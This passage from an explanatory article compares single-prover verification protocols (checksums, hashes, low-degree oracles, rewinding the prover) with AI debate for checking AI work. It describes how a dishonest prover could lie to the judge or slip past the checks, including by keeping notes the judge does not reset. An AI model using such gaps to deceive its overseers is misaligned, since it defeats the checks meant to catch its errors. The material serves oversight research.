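A small example uses four yes-or-no answers and allows one error. The checksum is two numbers, the plain sum and a weighted sum that multiplies each answer by its position. The first row shows the true answers, and each of the other rows has one error.

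| Answers | Sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Three of the lists have a sum of 2, but no two have the same pair of numbers. A prover who sends 2 and 5 is therefore committed to the fourth list. That list is wrong, but the prover can no longer switch to another that is equally close to the truth.

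In the repaired protocol, each proximity proof must also show that its list matches the checksums. At the first level, only one list close to the true one can match. That list determines the questions at the second level, where again only one nearby list can match, and so on. All the lists are fixed before the judge picks any entries, so the prover in the example can no longer look for 20 convenient pairs. Robustness then ensures that the output is right if the fixed lists contain few enough wrong answers.

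A hash would also fix the lists, but only against a prover who can't find collisions. The checksums hold against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they are much longer. In Chen and colleagues' construction, a checksum that allows 100 errors is about 200 numbers long.

### Hashes and low-degree oracles

With hashes, the protocol is simpler and doesn't have to treat each level separately. The prover sends the root of a hash tree over its whole list of questions and answers. It then uses Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove, with short messages, that it knows a list that matches the root and leads to the claimed output. The judge opens 2/ε random entries and checks them with the oracle.

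Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that needs no robustness, provided the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The judge queries the oracle only once. Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and a program queries it for the squares of 2, 5 and 8. The right answers are 4, 25 and 64, but the prover claims they are 4, 25 and 65.

The prover must commit to two polynomials, G(i) = 3i − 1, which gives the questions, and F, which gives its answers. It then proves that the program would reach the claimed output with these questions and answers. The judge picks a random point, say 10, and the prover must reveal G(10), which is 29, and F(10), which is 69 if F is the quadratic through its three answers. The oracle squares 29 and gets 33, not 69, so the judge rejects. Because the prover lied about one question, F agrees with the correct polynomial at only two of the 101 points, and the judge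 would catch the lie at any of the other 99.

The following table gives the resources each of the four protocols needs. The program has ℓ questions in d levels, a circuit of depth D, and an input of n bits. In the first two rows, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^−σ. The entries are growth rates that omit logarithmic factors and the length of the questions. The last two rows also omit the cryptographic overhead.

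| Protocol | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions independent of answers | any prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, d levels of questions | any prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with hashes | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | provers with limited computing power | 1 | about constant | n |

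In the first two rows, the judge asks few questions but may have to compute a lot. With a million questions and ε = 10%, εℓ is 100,000 before multiplying by the depth. A computation that tolerates 10% errors also tolerates 0.1%, so the parties can lower ε to 0.1%. This reduces εℓ to 1,000 but raises 1/ε from 10 to 1,000, so the judge needs many more human answers.

The single query in the last row relies on the oracle being a low-degree polynomial, and human judgment isn't known to be one. Chen and colleagues suggest using a database instead, such as a copy of the web, which a standard method can convert into such a polynomial. The judge would then need a trusted source for values at points that aren't database entries, like g(3, 5), and each of those values may depend on the whole database. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning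 model could learn.

### Robustness and sensitivity

Robustness is closely related to fractional block sensitivity, the number ρ that determines how Bob draws a branch in sensitivity-based debate. Li and colleagues show that ρ is at most on the order of 1/ε for an ε-robust computation.

If changing up to εℓ of the ℓ answers never changes the output, every sensitive block contains more than εℓ answers. The proof gives each answer a dual weight of 1/(εℓ), so each sensitive block has a total weight of more than 1, as the dual requires. The weights of all ℓ answers add up to 1/ε, so ρ is at most 1/ε.

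For the majority of 66 out of 99 papers, 1/ε is about 6.2 and ρ is about 3.9. The robust protocol spreads its checks evenly over all 99 papers, but Bob draws only from the 66 that Alice says support her claim.

However, a computation can have a low ρ without being robust. When Alice names one bad clause in a contract of 1,000, ρ is only 1, but a single wrong answer about that clause reverses the result.

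The difference grows with the depth of the tree. The earlier tree has five levels and 99 subclaims per claim, and every claim rests on 66 of them. If the top claim is false, at least 1.4 million of the 9.5 billion leaves are false, or about one in 6,700. Finding a false leaf with 95% probability would take about 20,000 evenly spread checks, compared with about 3,070 sensitivity-based debates.

A single prover would also have to go through all 9.5 billion leaves, whereas Alice expands only the branches Bob draws. Li and colleagues consider the two approaches incomparable for the related reason that Chen and colleagues' protocols need an explicit circuit from the start, while a debate can build its tree as it goes.

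### Rewinding the prover

Cross-examination uses saved copies of a debater to hold it to its original meaning. Guan and colleagues show that a judge can use saved copies in a similar way with a single prover, in place of both checksums and hashes.

The prover computes a long encoded record of the computation but doesn't send it. To read each entry, the judge resets the prover to its state just after finishing the record and asks for that entry. The prover's answers therefore can't depend on the judge's other questions, just as if it had written down the whole record in advance.

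The encoding spreads any error widely, so the judge can check that the record is sound by reading a few entries. The judge also checks a random sample of the oracle answers, as before. For an ε-robust computation, the number of oracle questions grows with 1/ε, and the honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit if ε isn't too small. The judge reads the circuit once, and its remaining time depends on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

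Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the digit classifier that served as the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. The classifier guessed the digit from each of many random selections of six pixels from an image, and a circuit reported whether most of the guesses were a given digit. As the number of selections rose from 256 to about 67 million, the judge needed only 74 to 80 of the classifier's answers. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as a direct run of the circuit, but the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run.

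The test shows that the protocol can run on large circuits, but the task didn't need a prover. As Guan and colleagues point out, the judge could have estimated the majority by looking at about as many selections itself. A prover becomes useful only when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The researchers also picked 50 images for which the vote was fairly robust, so the results don't show how often the vote is robust.

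Rewinding works only if the judge controls everything the prover can remember. If the prover can write notes to storage that the judge doesn't restore, it can learn what the judge has already asked, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### One prover or two debaters

Chen and colleagues argue that debate relies on assumptions that may be unrealistic. The two models need the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them has to be truthful. The researchers worry most about truthfulness because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and obfuscated arguments give good reason to doubt this.

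This criticism hardly applies to sensitivity-based debate. The judge could run Bob's small program itself, so the protocol already needs only one AI system.

The single-prover protocols make assumptions about the task instead of the debaters. Chen and colleagues require a program to be robust on every input, which a majority vote can't be, because some votes are close. Guan and colleagues require robustness only on the input in question, but neither protocol tests for it. If only 49 of 99 papers support a claim and the prover says that 50 do, it has told one lie, which 20 random checks would find only 20% of the time. In sensitivity-based debate, Alice would lose at once for resting her claim on such a narrow majority. A judge with a single prover could get similar protection by asking for proof that at least 66 papers support the claim, since the prover would then have to tell 17 lies.

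The protocols also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the judge rejects after a single mismatch. A prover that predicts human answers correctly 95% of the time may make too few errors to affect a computation that tolerates 10% wrong answers, but a judge that makes 20 checks would still reject it 64% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more checks to tell a careless prover from a dishonest one.

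Chen and colleagues also assume that someone has written the program, so the judge has a description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. They leave open how to check work that nobody knows how to specify, which includes much of what people might want from advanced AI.

Their own opening example is a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. They suggest that repeating questions could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if five people judge each of 1,000 clauses, three wrong answers about one clause can still hide a loophole, and a small random sample of the 5,000 answers is very unlikely to include any of them.

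The full-transcript protocol can handle this contract with one human judgment because the challenger goes through every clause and predicts what a lawyer would say. The impossibility result shows that a judge with a single prover can't avoid doing this work.
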